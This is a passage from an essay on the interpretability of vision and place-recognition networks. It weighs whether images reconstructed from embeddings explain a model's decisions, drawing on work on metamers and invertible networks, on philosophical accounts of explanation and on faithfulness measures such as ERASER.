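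Metamers show only some of the images that a network treats alike. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not sample evenly from all possible metamers. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search that does not need the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. At every layer, the search found images much farther from the original than metamers are. For the late layers of a standard network, other networks nevertheless recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers. The search method therefore partly determines whether a network's preimages look like noise or like objects.

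### Keeping only natural images

One reply is to disregard static and consider only images that could be real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues suggested something similar. A classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a category $y$ given an image $x$, and it can assign a category to a much larger region of possible images than real examples occupy. A model that also learned $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself, could lower its confidence in very improbable images. In 2014 no such model worked on images as large and varied as AlexNet's. Diffusion decoders now have a strong prior over images.

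Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the classifiers with fooling images as an additional category, but this did not reliably teach them to reject unnatural images. For the network trained on photographs, median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. A smaller network for handwritten digits did not improve. After 15 rounds of retraining, the program still found unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

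Considering only natural images solves part of the problem by excluding static, and it is reasonable to care most about the kinds of image a model will encounter. But many natural images still lead to the same decision, and the restriction can make a network look more like human vision than it is. Feather and colleagues avoided priors for this reason. When they added a smoothness penalty to the procedure for generating AlexNet's metamers, people recognised them more often, although AlexNet had not changed.

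The diffusion model's prior may also explain why other networks recognise the pictures of Neukirch and colleagues so well. Their diffusion model built the pictures from ResNet50's features, and SwinV2 did as well on them as ResNet50 did. Feather and colleagues, by contrast, found that other models generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet50. The studies used different procedures and did not match the features equally closely, so this is not a controlled comparison, but one obvious difference is that the diffusion model had already learned what objects such as toucans look like.

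Matching several networks at once can also produce recognisable images. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that metamers from the late layers of single networks are unrecognisable, but found that switching the search between networks every few steps could produce natural-looking images that people recognised. Switching removes features that only one network ignores or responds to, but those peculiarities may be exactly what we need to explain that network's decision. Agreement between networks does not guarantee a sensible image either. Nguyen and colleagues produced fooling images for 231 of 1,000 categories that received at least 90% confidence when the scores of three networks were averaged.

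An image can also look natural to people and still be unusual for the network. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, examined CLIP, a network that embeds images and text in the same space. He found the two directions in which the embeddings of a mixed collection of paintings varied most. Paintings by people largely separated from those by image generators along these directions, although nobody had trained CLIP to tell them apart. The separation remained substantial when he removed the colour or reduced the resolution to 112 by 112 pixels.

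Asperti then altered AI-generated paintings to move their embeddings along the main direction, while limiting how much any pixel could change. In one painting, the largest change in a colour value was 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost invisible. But the painting's position along the two directions moved by 0.47, a large shift for embeddings of length 1. He tried this on only a few images, and CLIP is not a place-recognition network, but the result shows why an image that looks like a convincing street scene may not be a normal input. In Sferrazza's larger test, about a third of the images rebuilt from CosPlace embeddings fell outside the region that real photographs occupied.

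### Information that the decision ignores

Even if a decoder added nothing and only one image could have produced the embedding, the rebuilt image could still mislead us if the embedding held information that the decision did not depend on. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with an invertible network, which turns an image of $d$ numbers into another $d$ numbers, $z = F(x)$, from which $F^{-1}$ recovers the image exactly. The decision depends only on the first 1,000 numbers in $z$, the category scores $z_s$, and not on the rest, $z_n$. The network classified reasonably well for its time, with an error rate of 29.5% on a standard set of photographs, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18 and 24.7% for ResNet50.

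They then took the scores from one photograph, $A$, and the remaining numbers from another, $B$, and computed

$$x_{\text{mixed}} = F^{-1}(z_s^A,\ z_n^B).$$

By construction, the network gives the mixed image exactly the same probabilities as photograph $A$ for all 1,000 categories, but the image looks like photograph $B$. Jacobsen and colleagues report that the unused numbers mostly determine how the image looks, so they could combine almost any visible content with almost any set of scores. To check whether this happens only in reversible networks, they adjusted one image until an ordinary ResNet152 gave it approximately the same scores as another, and they found the same failure.

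This is a counterexample to the argument for reconstructions. Running the network backwards from all of $z$ returns the exact original photograph, so the decision is preserved and nothing in the picture comes from a prior. Yet most of what we would see in that photograph comes from numbers in $z$ that the decision does not use.

The unused numbers can even contain good evidence about the right answer. In a simpler task, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a reversible network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 10. It was correct every time, but they could still move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer. A second classifier, trained only on the unused numbers, did not have this weakness. The first network had therefore computed but not used information that would have corrected its mistake. They attribute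 this to ordinary classifier training, which does not push a network to use further evidence once a few features are enough to get the answer right. They propose an additional penalty for category information that remains in $z_n$.

### A tower, a river and some snow

A place-recognition search may seem safe from this problem, because every number in the embedding affects the distances. But the choice between two stored photographs depends only on the difference between their distances. For a query embedding $q$ and stored embeddings $a$ and $b$,

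$$\lVert q-a\rVert^2 - \lVert q-b\rVert^2 = -2\,q\cdot(a-b) + \lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2.$$

The search ranks $a$ above $b$ when this is negative. The term $\lVert q\rVert^2$ has cancelled, and the last two terms do not involve the query, so the query can affect the choice only through its component along the direction $a-b$. With embeddings of 2,048 numbers, the query could change in 2,047 independent directions without affecting the choice between these two photographs.

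Imagine an embedding with just three numbers, which record how strongly a photograph shows a tower, a river and snow. Let the query be $q = (0.9,\ 0.8,\ 0.1)$ and the stored places be $a = (1,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and $b = (0.2,\ 0.8,\ 0)$. The squared distances are 0.02 to $a$ and 0.50 to $b$, so the search chooses $a$. Since $a-b = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0)$, the difference simplifies to

$$0.96 - 1.6\,q_{\text{tower}},$$

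and $a$ wins whenever the tower value is above 0.6. The river may fill most of the photograph, and a good decoder would paint it prominently, but its value makes no difference to the choice. Neither does the trace of snow.

Now suppose that we feed three different reconstructions back to the model and get the following embeddings.

| Image | Embedding | Distance from $q$ | Difference in squared distances | Place chosen |
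|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | 0 | −0.48 | $a$ |
| Fainter tower | (0.7, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.20 | −0.16 | $a$ |
| Still fainter tower | (0.55, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.35 | +0.08 | $b$ |
| River missing | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | 0.80 | −0.48 | $a$ |

The reconstruction with a tower value of 0.7 passes the looser round-trip test and has the closest embedding of the three. But its only error is in the tower value, which determines the choice, and the lead over $b$ shrinks to a third of its original size. The image without a river has the most distant embedding, yet it preserves both the choice and the lead exactly. We therefore cannot tell from the preserved decision or the embedding distance whether a reconstruction is accurate in the part that matters to the decision.

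Comparing many samples could give us good evidence that the embedding records a river, but it would still be wrong to say that the river is why the search chose $a$ over $b$.

We can add a third stored place, $c = (1,\ 0.1,\ 0)$, which has the tower but hardly any river. The tower does not distinguish $a$ from $c$, and $a$ wins because the query's river value is above 0.45. The river now matters, although the query's embedding has not changed and a decoder would generate the same images as before.

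Real embeddings do not have a separate number for each kind of object, and a real database contains thousands of alternatives. A feature that does not distinguish the right place from its closest rivals may still help to exclude many others. For example, if all the leading candidates are on the same riverbank, the river can't be used to choose between them, but it may be the reason no inland street is among them. An explanation of a match should therefore specify which alternatives the match is being compared with.

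### Tying the picture to the computation

Another reply is to use the computation that produced the embedding instead of searching for any image that gives the right one. *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026), a preprint, develops such a method and first measures the problem of multiple preimages. For each of 16 photographs, a standard search adjusted pixels for 2,000 steps from three random starts to match the photograph's ResNet18 features. The features matched closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.958, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But the resulting images had an average similarity of only 0.035 to the original photographs, and those from different starts had a similarity of only 0.101 to each other.

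Shu's method starts by running the original photograph through the network. Near any particular input, each stage of the network behaves approximately like multiplication by a matrix $J$, which describes how small changes in the stage's input would change its output. The method then works backwards from the chosen feature, one stage at a time. If $h$ is the output of a stage and $C$ is its number of channels, the method estimates the input that produced it in two steps:

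$$u_0 = G\left(\frac{J^{\top}h}{C}\right), \qquad u = u_0 + D\left(J^{\top}(h - Ju_0)\right).$$

Ordinary backpropagation would pass back the term $J^{\top}h$. This term follows the right connections through the network, but it measures sensitivity without recovering the stage's input. The matrix map $G$ converts it into an estimate of that input. The second step multiplies the estimate by $J$, compares the result with $h$, and uses another map, $D$, to correct the error. In most of the image experiments, Shu fitted $G$ and $D$ on 4,096 images. The method can then process new photographs without a new search.

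On the same 16 photographs, the resulting images had a similarity of 0.939 to the originals. Shu cautions against reading this as a clear improvement over the standard search, because the new method has access to how the network responds to the original photograph. The method does remove the arbitrary choice between preimages, since the same photograph and feature always give the same image once $G$ and $D$ are set. A feature of zero gives a blank image, so the method does not add a fixed template.

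In a control experiment, Shu took a feature from photograph $A$ but used the matrices $J$ from photograph $B$. With ResNet18, the resulting image had a similarity of 0.939 to $B$ and only 0.034 to $A$. Swapping the photographs gave nearly the same result in reverse. In both cases, the image resembled the photograph that supplied the matrices, not the one that supplied the feature. The feature does have some influence, since choosing different channels of ResNet18 gave images with an average similarity of only 0.497 to each other.

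Shu regards this dependence on the photograph as part of what the method is meant to capture, and does not treat resemblance to the photograph as proof of a correct inversion. That is reasonable if the aim is to trace a feature through one particular computation. But someone who wants to know what an embedding contains faces a version of the problem with the unaltered photograph, since the image looks like the original largely because the method used the original to make it.

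The method also does not show by itself what the decision depended on. Shu applied it to ViT-B/32, a classifier that divides an image into 49 patches and keeps a separate set of numbers for each. At the last stage tested, the method could still turn each patch's numbers into an image, but setting those numbers to zero did not affect the decision because the final classifier uses only an additional set of numbers that belongs to no patch. At an earlier stage, setting the numbers to zero for the patches that a separate score ranked highest reduced the top category's lead over the runner-up by 0.373 more than doing so for random patches (95% interval 0.217 to 0.544).

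Shu also ranked groups of channels by how much they appeared to support the decision, using 16 bird photographs for each of three networks. In all 48 combinations of network, layer and group size, replacing the highest-ranked channels with their average values reduced the predicted category's lead more than replacing random channels did. This is good evidence that the highest-ranked channels contributed to the decisions. Shu obtained it by changing the networks' internal values and measuring the result, which did not require the inverted images.

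## What makes an account an explanation

Philosophers disagree about what an explanation has to do. Some require it to derive the event from general laws, and others want it to describe the causes or mechanism that produced the event. Others think it should tell us why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative, and on pragmatic accounts, the audience must come to understand it. On its own, a reconstruction such as Sferrazza's painted street falls short of each standard for a different reason.

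### Being right without having reasons

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, often discuss an expert chicken-sexer, who separates newly hatched male chicks from females. The two look almost identical to an untrained eye. In the philosophers' version, the expert sorts the chicks very accurately but can't say what she goes by, although real sexers are taught where to look. Some philosophers think she knows which chicks are male, because her way of forming beliefs is reliable. Others think she doesn't know unless she can give a reason.

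Whichever side is right, the case distinguishes being reliable from having reasons, and a high Recall@$K$ shows only that a place-recognition system is reliable. A successful round-trip test shows that the rebuilt image contains something the system responds to, but not which features it uses. Suppose we recorded the sexer's brain activity while she looked at a male chick, and an artist who knows chicks well painted one from the recording. If she calls the painted chick male, the painting must contain something she responds to. But the artist would have included every typical male feature, so we still would not know which one she uses.

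*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares a network that we know only by its inputs and outputs to an oracle. An oracle's record of correct predictions is a good reason to believe its next one, but it doesn't explain why that prediction should be true.

For some purposes, evidence that a system works may be all we need. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, lists reliance on such evidence, called reliabilism, among the alternatives to explaining medical models. The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further and doubts that interpretability is as important as people assume. She argues that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as preventing discrimination, and can often pursue that aim directly. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, cites her 2020 paper for the worry that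 the field's central terms have no agreed meaning.

Work on place recognition gives Krishnan's argument some support. Kim and colleagues exposed AnyLoc's sensitivity to lighting by adding photographs to a database. They didn't need an explanation of AnyLoc to do this, but they did have to think of the test. The network that Arandjelović and colleagues trained to rely on parked cars would do well on any test that used photographs taken at the same time as the database. Someone who knew it relied on cars would know which other test to run. Krishnan's argument is therefore most convincing when we can list the likely failures in advance.

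### Deriving the decision from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, give the example of a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury. The explanation combines particular conditions, such as the hot water, with general laws about how glass and mercury expand, and the brief drop follows logically from them. Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements:

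- The description of the event must follow logically from the explaining statements.
- The explaining statements must include general laws, and the derivation must need them.
- Observation or experiment must be able to test the explaining statements, at least in principle.
- The explaining statements must be true.

By this standard, a network's arithmetic explains every decision it makes. The conditions are the pixels of the photograph, the network's weights and the stored embeddings. The general statements are that the network turns any image $x$ into $f(x)$ and that the search always returns the stored photograph nearest to $f(x)$. Together they imply that the system returns a certain San Francisco street. These rules hold for every possible photograph and allow exact predictions, even if they describe a single machine and are not laws of nature.

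Hempel and Oppenheim hold that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know that the event occurred. This makes explanation too easy, because anyone who can run the network and write down every multiplication could then explain its decisions without knowing whether it used the skyline or the cars.

The painted street fails for the opposite reason, because nothing follows from a picture until someone states what it shows and adds a general rule. Hempel and Oppenheim similarly argue that identifying shooting stars as pieces of a comet explains their light only if we also assume the laws by which friction produces heat and light. They were responding to the economist W. S. Jevons, who thought the identification was enough. Likewise, the junction shared by the painted street and the photograph explains a match only together with a rule such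 as "CosPlace puts photographs with the same junction layout close together". The picture may suggest this rule, but testing it would require many photographs.

We can construct a valid derivation from the reconstruction. Suppose the search returns a place for the rebuilt image with a large enough lead over every other place, and the rebuilt image's embedding is close enough to the photograph's. The triangle inequality then guarantees that the search returns the same place for the photograph. This derivation arguably meets all four requirements, but it does not explain the match.

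A standard objection to Hempel and Oppenheim's account is that we can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. The rebuilt image is like the shadow because the decoder produces it from the embedding. We can infer something about the embedding from the image, but the image did not cause the embedding or the match.

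### Finding the causes

Causal accounts avoid this problem by requiring the explanation to follow the order in which things happened. Wesley Salmon defended a causal-mechanical theory of explanation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* traces how later philosophers of mechanism took it up. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. On this view, explaining an event means describing the parts that produced it, what each part did and how they worked together.

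In NetVLAD, for example, the parts include the features at each position in the photograph and the stored embeddings. The activities include pooling the features into one vector and measuring distances. For a system with a decoder attached, there are two separate paths:

$$x \rightarrow e \rightarrow \text{place}, \qquad e \rightarrow \hat{x}.$$

The decoder produces the reconstructed street image $\hat{x}$ at the end of the second path. If we deleted the decoder, the system would choose the same place by the same steps. The image therefore doesn't describe any part of the mechanism that made the decision, though it can be evidence about one stage of that mechanism, the embedding.

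A full description of the mechanism would be nearly as long as the network's arithmetic, so we also need to know which parts made a difference. We can test this with James Woodward's theory of causation, summarised by Fleisher, in which one thing is a cause of another if a precise change to the first, with other things held fixed, changes the second across a variety of circumstances. Woodward calls the change to the first thing an intervention.

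In the earlier example with a tower, a river and snow, the tower is by this test a cause of the choice of $a$ over $b$, but the river is not.

Reconstructing a street image from an unaltered embedding involves no intervention, so the image can't show what made the difference to the model's decision. We could change the embedding and reconstruct the image again, but this would show only what the reconstruction depends on. Erasing a tower from the reconstruction and running the search on the edited image would be an intervention, but it would test the decision about the reconstruction. The original photograph has a different embedding, so the same edit to the photograph might have a different effect.

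### Why this place and not another

*Explainable AI* (2017) presents a further requirement, that an explanation address a contrast, as perhaps the most important result from the social sciences. According to the paper, most philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists who study the subject think every "why" question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the questioner expected or had in mind instead. The questioner often leaves Q unstated. The paper also reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that such questions are often easier to answer than a request for all the causes of P, because we only need to find the difference between the two cases.

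This suits place recognition. In the example, the tower is the answer to "why $a$ rather than $b$?" and the river is the answer to "why $a$ rather than $c$?", but a picture decoded from the query alone is the same for both questions.

A decoder could nevertheless help to answer contrastive questions if we gave it a second embedding. We can move the query's embedding $q$ straight towards the rival until the search would be undecided between the two places:

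$$q' = q + t\,(b-a), \qquad t = \frac{\lVert q-b\rVert^2 - \lVert q-a\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert a-b\rVert^2}.$$

With the values from the example, $t = 0.48/1.28 = 0.375$. The tower value falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the point at which $a$ stops winning, while the river and snow values stay the same. If we decoded $q$ and $q'$ from the same starting noise, a good decoder would show the tower fading and the river staying. For the rival $c$, the river would fade instead.

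This would be a better explanation than a single reconstruction because it would depend on the foil. It would still need checking, because the decoder's prior could add other differences and there may be no real photograph with the embedding $q'$. The difference between the pictures would be a hypothesis about what to change in the original photograph.

The smallest change that reverses a decision may also be useless to a person. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) examines, in the words of its subtitle, "why counterfactual explanations produce adversarial examples in deep neural networks". An adversarial example is an input that has been changed, often too slightly to notice, so that a network gives a different answer. Such a change answers a contrastive question, because without it the decision would have been different, but a pattern of tiny changes in pixel values will not help most people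 understand the decision.

### Explanations that someone can use

Pragmatic accounts hold that the purpose of an explanation is to produce understanding. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that researchers need to say what it means to understand a model before they can say what would explain it. He also wants to relax the requirement that an explanation be true, which he considers impossible to meet for many machine-learning models. In his view, the best way to understand a model is through simpler models that approximate it.

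*A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) takes three findings about everyday explanation from a survey by Tim Miller. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, cite only one or two causes, and adapt their explanations to what the listener already believes. A street image rebuilt from an embedding shows the road, the sky and every building at once without singling any of them out, so the viewer must guess which to cite as causes.

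A pragmatic account can reject an explanation that satisfies its audience. Fleisher distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding. On his account, a person understands a decision if they accept an explanation that contains information about relevant causal patterns and can use that information. Someone who understands why CosPlace matched a photograph, for example, should be able to predict whether it would still match if a van hid the ground floor.

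The user study by Giulivi and colleagues is some evidence that reconstructions can give people this kind of ability, but participants did not have to predict what would happen if the image changed. A place-recognition study could test this by showing people a reconstruction and several edited versions of the photograph, then asking which versions the system would still match. If they did no better than people given the photograph without the reconstruction, the reconstruction would not have helped them understand the decision in Fleisher's sense, even if they liked it.

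### Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

Páez's willingness to give up truth conflicts with an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use models that are interpretable from the start. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an account of how the model works, not how the world works. Let $f$ be a black box, a model whose workings people can't follow, and let $g$ be a simpler model that someone offers as its explanation. If $g$ gave the same output as $f$ for every input, we could use $g$ instead. So if we do need $f$, $g$ must give a different output for some inputs, and the explanation is wrong for those inputs.

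*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the rule Rudin draws from this, which is that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

Her argument is strong against a substitute model presented as a complete account of $f$, but weaker against an explanation of one decision. Such an explanation can be true but too incomplete to replace the model. For example, "The search chose $a$ over $b$ because of the tower" may be entirely true, but no one could run a place-recognition system on it. Even a substitute that matched every output of $f$ would not necessarily explain how $f$ works, because two programs can give identical answers by different methods.

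Fleisher replies on behalf of explanations that really are partly false. His main example is LIME, a method that greys out regions of an image in many combinations, runs the network on each version and fits a simple formula to the results. In its usual form the formula is

$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1z_1 + \dots + w_nz_n,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if it is grey. A large weight $w_i$ means that showing region $i$ raised the score. Versions closer to the original image count for more in the fitting. The network does not add up regions in this way, and the formula sometimes gives a different answer from the network's.

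Fleisher states the objection to such methods in three premises: the explaining model computes a different function from the original, it matches the original's outputs imperfectly, and a model with both faults probably provides no significant understanding. He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models with the same faults. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not attract one another. A well-known model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations.

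Fleisher suggests three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealisation rather than an error. It makes the model simple enough to follow, it shows which factors did not matter, or it removes other influences so that one causal pattern stands out. For him, these signs count only if the model also succeeds in the usual ways, such as by making good predictions. He argues that LIME passes because its formula is simple, it greys out the regions it treats as irrelevant, and it concentrates on small changes to the input. He concedes that current methods often disagree about the same decision and that adversaries can manipulate some of them.

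The image rebuilt from the embedding does much worse on these tests. LIME's formula predicts how the network will respond to a new combination of grey regions, and anyone can check the prediction. A decoder turns embeddings into images but doesn't predict decisions. Its picture is also no simpler than a photograph of the same size, and a single picture doesn't show which parts the viewer should ignore. Several pictures from one embedding would help, as would the white regions that Giulivi and colleagues add, but those regions come from a heatmap.

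Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a failed idealisation in a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To reduce computation, the model's makers treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much farther. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and its makers later removed the distortion. The gas law also contains falsehoods, and Sullivan asks why they are acceptable when the distortion in the nitrogen model was not.

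An obvious answer in the nitrogen case is that the distortion affected the comparison people wanted to make. The same answer applies to reconstructions. If we want to know whether an embedding records the layout of a junction, it does not matter that the decoder invents the colour of the houses. The idealisation reply can cover this use if we have checked the layout against images made without the embedding. It does not cover using the reconstruction to judge how much the houses and the sky each contributed to the match, because the decoder's prior can change the answer by making one of them more prominent.

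In an earlier paper that follows up *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to explaining something in the world with an opaque model is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, rather than our ignorance of its inner details. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. A network that recognises streets by parked cars has a poor link to the streets because the cars will move.

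*Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) challenges parts of this view, but explains that, under it, a model gives only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how something could have come about, until researchers reduce the link uncertainty. Sullivan is concerned with the link between a network and the world, but we can ask the same about the link between a rebuilt image of a street and the network. An image with a prominent tower shows one way the network could have recognised the place. We need evidence from the network itself to show that it did recognise the place that way.

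### Criteria written for neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose criteria for explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. They count an explanation as valid in this field only if it concerns the network itself and not the larger system around it, refers to things that exist in the network, traces a causal chain step by step, and makes predictions that could turn out false. They do not dismiss other kinds of explanation as useless.

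The condition about the larger system excludes explanations of "why $a$ rather than $b$?" as well as reconstructions, because such explanations must include the stored photographs and so concern the whole system, not the network alone. This is a reason to treat the condition as a boundary between fields of research, which is roughly how Ayonrinde and Jaburi justify it. The painted street fails the causal condition for the reason already given. Whether it could be false depends on the claim that accompanies it. A claim such as "the position of parked cars does not affect the embedding" is easy to test, but "CosPlace sees the city like this" is too vague.

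They also adopt three criteria, from work by Jacqueline Harding, for when a network's internal activity represents some feature $Z$ of the input:

- The activity carries information about $Z$.
- The network uses that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task.
- The activity can misrepresent $Z$, so that if we insert the information from another input, the network tends to respond as if $Z$ were present.

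A well-controlled reconstruction can meet one of these criteria by showing that an embedding carries information about a tower. Testing the other two requires changing the embedding and observing the result. For instance, we might transfer whatever encodes the tower from one photograph's embedding to another's and check whether the search starts to prefer places with towers.

A valid explanation may still be wrong or worse than a rival. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two groups of researchers who studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both appeared valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect explanatory virtues, which are properties they regard as signs of truth. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the data it was meant to fit, and fruitfulness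 is the probability it gives to data that researchers obtain later. Other virtues include simplicity, precision, the ability to account for many observations together, and an appeal to general laws.

One virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation has it if no small change to $E$ would raise the score

$$\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is accuracy and $k(E)$ measures complexity. Suppose we claim that CosPlace relies on rooflines, and our account gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 16 test results. Fifteen turn out as predicted. We could add an exception for the photograph that did not, raising the probability of that result from 0.1 to 0.9. This improves the first term by $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits. But merely identifying one photograph among 16 takes 4 bits, so the exception lowers the score. If the exception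 also covered many later failures, it could be worth adding.

Interpretations of reconstructed street images are often easy to vary. We can attribute the presence or absence of windows to either the network or the decoder. An account that allows for every outcome has to spread its probability over all of them, so it scores poorly on precision, which measures how definite its predictions are.

These formulas make comparing explanations more disciplined, but they don't determine which one is best. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. To calculate accuracy, someone must also turn the explanation into probabilities, which is hard for a sentence about rooflines and harder for a picture.

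Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the more basic possibility that a network might depend on "alien concepts", which people could not understand even with help. They conjecture that little or nothing important in networks is alien in this way, but they offer no argument and leave the conjecture to future work. Reconstructions are poorly suited to testing it because a decoder trained on streets can only produce images of streets. If CosPlace matched photographs by some property that people have no concept for, the reconstruction would still show houses, windows and sky.

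## What faithfulness means, and what it is confused with

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a program trained on human-written explanations to write reasons for a model's decisions. Its training rewards reasons that a person would give, whether or not the model used them. A street decoder has a similar bias, because its training rewards images that look like real streets.

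Jacovi and Goldberg think confusing the two can be dangerous. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge would probably disregard an unconvincing one.

### The same answer by a different method

An explanation can agree with a model's output, its process, both or neither. It agrees with the output if it leads to the same decisions as the model. *UFO* (2023), a paper on explaining image classifiers through concepts, distinguishes three grades of this agreement. In the strictest, the explanation reproduces all of the model's scores on every possible image; in the next, it does so on a particular collection of images; and in the loosest, it reproduces only the predicted label.

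An explanation agrees with the process if it describes how the model reached its decisions. Suppose a place-recognition network relies entirely on parked cars. The network that Arandjelović and colleagues trained on simultaneous photographs relied on them partly. We test several explanations of our hypothetical network on photographs taken at the same time as those in the database, so the same cars appear in both. An explanation can have any combination of output agreement, process agreement and plausibility.

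| Explanation | Same output? | Same process? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It compared the parked cars" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The network's full arithmetic, one multiplication at a time | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It compared the buildings" | Yes | No | Yes |
| A table listing the answer for each test photograph | Yes | No | No |
| "It compared the cars' colours", when it also used their positions | Not always | Roughly | Yes |
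| The full arithmetic, rounded so heavily that close decisions change | Not always | Roughly | No |
| "It read the street signs", when few photographs contain one | No | No | Yes |
| "It counted the clouds" | No | No | No |

The explanation about buildings is the most worrying, because it is convincing and passes every test on these photographs. Photographs from another day would show that it is false, since the cars would have changed while the buildings stayed the same. Testing agreement over a wider range of images rules out more false explanations. But even an explanation that meets the strictest grade in *UFO* may not describe the method the model uses to reach its output. The round-trip test checks only the output, and only for one image at a time.

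### Three assumptions behind the tests

Researchers have no independent record of a network's reasoning to compare with an explanation, so they test for signs of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind these tests, and leave open whether the assumptions are true.

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. An explanation that can itself make decisions is unfaithful if its decisions differ from the model's.
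- **The prediction assumption:** on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs.
- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. A heatmap can then be faithful, and researchers can test it by erasing the parts it marks.

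The model assumption is false in general. One program can multiply 6 by 4 by repeated addition while another looks up the answer, and a good explanation should distinguish the two.

The prediction assumption is more reasonable, but a network might recognise a street by its sign in one photograph and by its façades in another where the sign is slightly blurred. A test based on this assumption is also easy to pass. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that an explanation that never changes is the least sensitive to changes in the input. Treating a successful round trip as proof of shared reasoning requires an even stronger assumption, because a reconstruction need not resemble the original photograph, as with the metamers of Feather and colleagues.

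Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation loses information because it only approximates the model's reasoning, so a determined critic will eventually find an input where the two differ. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some kinds of input but not others.

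Like Rudin's argument, this one works best against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. But many useful explanations of single decisions, such as "the tower mattered most", are also approximate, and for these a degree of faithfulness is more informative than a yes or no. Jacovi and Goldberg leave it to other researchers to define the scale.

### Keeping the evidence and removing it

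Two widely used measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of tests for models that classify text. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its chosen category for the input $x$. Let $R$ be the part of the input that the explanation selects, $x^{R}$ the input with only that part kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with that part removed. Then

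$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the selected part alone nearly preserves the model's confidence. Comprehensiveness should be high, which means the model loses confidence when that part is removed. A negative comprehensiveness score means the model became more confident without the supposed evidence.

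Suppose a classifier gives the right street a probability of 0.90 for a full photograph, 0.85 when only the street sign is visible, and 0.80 when only the sign is hidden. The sufficiency score is then 0.05 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.10.

These numbers support the claim that the sign is nearly sufficient for the model's confidence. But the rest of the photograph is nearly sufficient too, so the numbers do not support the claim that the model needed the sign or recognised the street because of it.

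The result also depends on the probability the model gives a blank image. If the sign and the rest of the photograph contributed independently, as the linearity assumption requires, the sign would add the same amount whether or not the rest was visible. It adds 0.10 when the rest is visible, so it would also have to add 0.10 to a blank image, which would then need a probability of 0.75. If the model actually gives the blank image 0.02, the sign adds 0.83 to it but only 0.10 when the rest of the photograph is visible, so no single number describes the sign's contribution.

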